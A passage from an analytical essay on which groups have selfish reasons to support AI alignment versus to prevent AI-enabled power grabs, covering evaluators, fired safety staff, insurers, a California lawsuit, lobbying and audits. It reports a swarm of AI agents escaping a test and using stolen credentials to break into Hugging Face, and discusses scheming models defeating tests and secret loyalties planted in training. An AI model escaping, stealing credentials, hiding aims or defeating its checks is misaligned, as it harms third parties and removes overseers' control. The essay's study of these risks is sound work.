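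That explanation is plausible, and if rivals used the information to speed up, everyone might be less safe. But withholding it means outsiders have to take the conclusions on trust. METR did secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. In October Anthropic also announced that six METR staff would get access much like its own employees', and that Anthropic would not be able to veto their reports. Rivalry hinders outside scrutiny here, although a competitor would gladly publicise any failure it could find. Competitors also have little reason to expose a weakness that all their models share.

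### Safety staff

Employees are the people best placed to discover a hidden failure. They have access that customers lack, and their reputations would suffer if a system they had approved did serious harm. But their employer can fire them, and those who own shares in the company gain if it gets ahead.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

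The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

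Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says it had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to a news site concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They also said they feared the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

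These accounts don't show who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but a director with something to hide could use the same power against anyone who might expose it. Even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases, the remaining staff will be more careful about what they tell evaluators if they think that working closely with one could get them dismissed.

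### Armed forces and would-be dictators

Governments would pay a great deal for AI that obeys them. An army cannot use a drone that ignores an order to turn back, and a spy agency will not want a system that a foreign rival has corrupted. Armed forces can insist on inspections that an ordinary customer would never get. They have the most reason to fix failures that show up in exercises or put their own troops at risk. But if an enemy is also deploying AI, a general may accept a system with unknown flaws because he thinks waiting is riskier.

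A would-be dictator also has one of the strongest selfish reasons to want AI aligned, because he would have nobody else to protect him if his army of machines turned on him. Some of alignment's most motivated supporters could therefore be the people whom everyone else most needs to stop. They would fund research into making AI obey, and would be happy for it to obey only them.

### Insurers and state prosecutors

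Insurers could in principle charge a company every year for a distant risk, as they have done before. Steam boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century America, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered. A factory owner who ignored the inspector could lose the insurance.

Boilers suited insurers because they blew up one at a time. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so an insurer can set a price. If all 10,000 use the same AI model and one flaw affects them all, the average loss is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $10 billion in a year.

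Some insurers have reacted cautiously to AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from the startup Armilla that cover losses caused by chatbots' mistakes.

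When an insurer excludes a risk, the insured company has some reason to be careful because it must bear the loss itself, but the insurer has no reason to inspect the risk. Insurers seem likely to press for fewer chatbot errors and do nothing about the worst cases, because a policy against the end of civilisation would be worthless to both sides.

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of people who were never a company's customers. Most attorneys general are elected, so a popular lawsuit may also help their careers. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

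The suit shows how a visible accident can give alignment a powerful supporter within months. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts use such accidents to make developers pay in advance for risks they now mostly impose on others. Courts would award extra damages when AI caused harm that could easily have been far worse, because nobody will be able to sue after a real catastrophe. This still requires an accident small enough to survive and obvious enough to prove in court, and a system that concealed its aims until it was very capable might never cause one.

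### The public, lobbyists and the draft bill

In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80% of American adults favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. But few people choose a candidate on this issue, and voters may support a politician who disappoints them on AI because they like the politician's position on taxes. Companies that would have to obey the rules have a much more concentrated interest in them than voters do.

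Donations for the 2026 elections show the difference. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic, itself an AI company, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. This was the largest known gift to the safety side, but less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had already raised.

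Such groups like to back probable winners, so their win rate is a poor measure of what their money achieves. The cryptocurrency industry is a better guide to how the money might work. In 2024 its main political group, Fairshake, spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump won the state easily. But every other senator could see that opposing the industry might draw similar spending against them, and in 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill can weigh the same risk long before anyone votes.

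People who campaign for alignment can also provoke the rivalry that protects against power grabs. They raise large sums, place allies in government and argue about which values AI should have. To somebody who doesn't share their fears, this looks like another faction trying to take control of an important technology, and resisting it is reasonable. Because motives are hard to verify from outside, the suspicion that might stop a plotter can also hold back a sincere safety campaign.

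Anthropic supports regulation more than most AI companies do, but its interests still affect the kind it proposes. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it had worded this part too imprecisely and would rewrite it.

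In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the other bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would have displaced so much state law, Mowshowitz doubted that passing it was clearly better than passing nothing. State officials, such as California's, have been quick to act against AI companies, so a federal law that restricted those officials could weaken one of the few powerful supporters of alignment. Anthropic may have had better reasons for the draft than self-interest. A single national rule is easier to follow than fifty, and a modest bill is more likely to pass. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has also filed to go public, which would bring in investors who want growth and legally require the company to tell them about serious risks.

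### Few people are on the AI's side

So far this supports the fifth premise. Alignment has many selfish supporters, but most of them want to prevent the smaller failures. The best reply is that alignment needs fewer supporters because hardly anyone opposes it.

A power grab always has at least one person working to make it succeed, but almost nobody wants AI to take over. Exceptions include Richard Sutton, an AI pioneer, who has argued that people should accept AI as humanity's successor and not try to prevent the transition. But views like this have few supporters, and no army or large company is trying to bring about a takeover. Most developers would immediately adopt a cheap and reliable way to align AI, as they did with training from human judgements, whereas everyone planning a coup would oppose a cheap and reliable way to prevent coups.

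Most people who stand in the way of alignment are pursuing other goals. Investors want returns, companies want to release a model before a competitor does, and officials want to stay ahead of China. They object to delay, and would stop objecting if safety work took no extra time. This makes them easier to deal with than someone plotting a power grab, since a subsidy, a better tool or a rule that binds their competitors could change their minds. But they can still do harm, because skipping a test leaves the same gap whether a company does it to save a month or out of malice, and the first motive is far more common.

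A scheming AI would itself be an adversary. It would have reasons to defeat the tests and, unlike a human plotter, might not need anyone's help.

A secret loyalty would be as invisible to an attacker's rivals as an accidental hidden aim would be to a customer. Whether selfish defenders appear may therefore depend less on whether the danger comes from a person or a machine than on whether anybody can see it coming. People quickly oppose an openly announced coup or an agent that deletes files, but few oppose a plot built into a model's training, or a model that has come to deceive its makers by accident, until somebody exposes it.

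### Starting risk and the value of extra work

If power grabs have much stronger opponents, extra work on preventing them may achieve less, because those opponents have already removed some of the risk.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody will attempt an AI-enabled power grab, and a proposed safeguard would prevent a fifth of the attempts that defenders would otherwise fail to stop. (All these numbers are invented.)

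| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Risk without the safeguard | Risk with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 8% | 2 percentage points |
| Nine-tenths | 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 percentage points |

The same safeguard reduces risk five times as much where defenders are weak. Suppose misaligned AI also has a 20% chance of attempting a takeover, and the weaker constituencies for alignment would prevent only half of these attempts, leaving a 10% risk. A measure that removed a fifth of that risk would lower it by 2 percentage points. In the well-defended case, a safeguard against power grabs would have to eliminate the entire risk to achieve the same reduction. On these figures, someone who strongly believes that motivated defenders can stop power grabs should put more effort into alignment.

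The table gives the safeguard the same effectiveness in both rows, which may be wrong. The attempts that get past good defenders are likely to be the fastest and best hidden, so an ordinary safeguard might stop fewer than a fifth of them. A safeguard designed for those attempts, such as a search for secret loyalties, might stop more.

It also leaves out cost, which motivated defenders may reduce. An alignment researcher may have to invent a new method. Someone who warns a legislature about a flaw in the army's plan for controlling its AI may only have to explain the flaw, because people with staff, money and legal powers then have their own reasons to fix it. Suppose the alignment project costs $100 million and saves 2 points, while the warning costs $10 million and saves 0.4. The alignment project then saves 0.2 points per $10 million, so the warning does twice as much good per dollar, even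 though it removes much less risk in total.

Such bargains stop working once a legislature understands the flaw, because it gains nothing from a second warning. They also work only when information is all the listeners lack. Most of the large law firms that settled did so knowing that the orders against them were legally weak. A warning can also give an ambitious listener the idea of a power grab.

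80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on concentration of power through AI, and even fewer doing so full time. This matters because the first people to study a neglected problem can often find improvements that are easy to make and obvious in hindsight. The group nevertheless ranks takeover by AI as the most pressing problem. It advises most people to keep concentration of power in mind without working on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire, but makes an exception for people well placed to help. It also says that nobody can yet tell how solvable concentration of power is, because so few people have tried to solve it.

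### Audits and security

Some work helps with both problems. 80,000 Hours thinks that audits of AI systems and better security inside AI companies seem quite tractable ways to stop people from training AI to serve themselves, and both also help against accidental misalignment. An auditor can look for a hidden aim without knowing whether somebody planted it. Anthropic's risk report has a section arguing that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and several sections on misalignment that arises by accident. Controls on who can change a model could stop an employee from inserting a secret loyalty or an AI system from tampering with its successor.

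If an audit programme cut the risk from misalignment by 2 points and the risk from power grabs by 0.4, the total reduction would be 2.4 points, and someone who swapped the two numbers would still fund it. The two risks probably also rise and fall together. AI companies that have never looked for secret loyalties probably haven't looked very hard for scheming either, so a successful AI-enabled coup would be a sign that the country had neglected both.

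An auditor looking for accidental misalignment may only need to report privately to the chief executive, who does not want to lose control of the company's own product. But if the model has a secret loyalty, the chief executive may have ordered it. An audit meant to catch both problems therefore needs auditors whom the company's leaders cannot dismiss and who can report their findings to somebody outside the company. Security rules that let only a handful of people examine a model would protect it from thieves, but would also protect a plot among those people, so it is safer to limit who can alter the model than who can inspect it.
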